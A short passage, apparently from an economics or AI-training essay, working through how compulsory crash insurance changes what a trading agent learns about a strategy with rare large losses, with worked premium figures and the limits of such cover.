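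Compulsory crash insurance also protects against sudden falls. It can affect training even if the data contain no crash, because its price gives the agent information about crash risk that past returns lack. Suppose an agent that runs the 1%-or-minus-49% strategy has to buy cover that reduces the crash loss to 10%, before the cost of the cover. The cover pays 39% of capital with a probability of 2% each month, so its fair price is 0.78% of capital a month. In a record without a crash, the strategy now earns 0.22% a month instead of 1%. If the insurer charges 50% more than the fair price, the strategy loses 0.17% even in ordinary months, and the agent learns to avoid it.

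This works only if someone sells cover for the relevant risk at a price that reflects the danger, and can pay in a crash. It can also make a legitimate business much less attractive. In the three-state market, ruling out any crash loss more than halved the best Sharpe ratio. Jurek estimates a much lower cost for currency carry trades, 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points a year, but cover renewed every month gives little protection against a slow decline.
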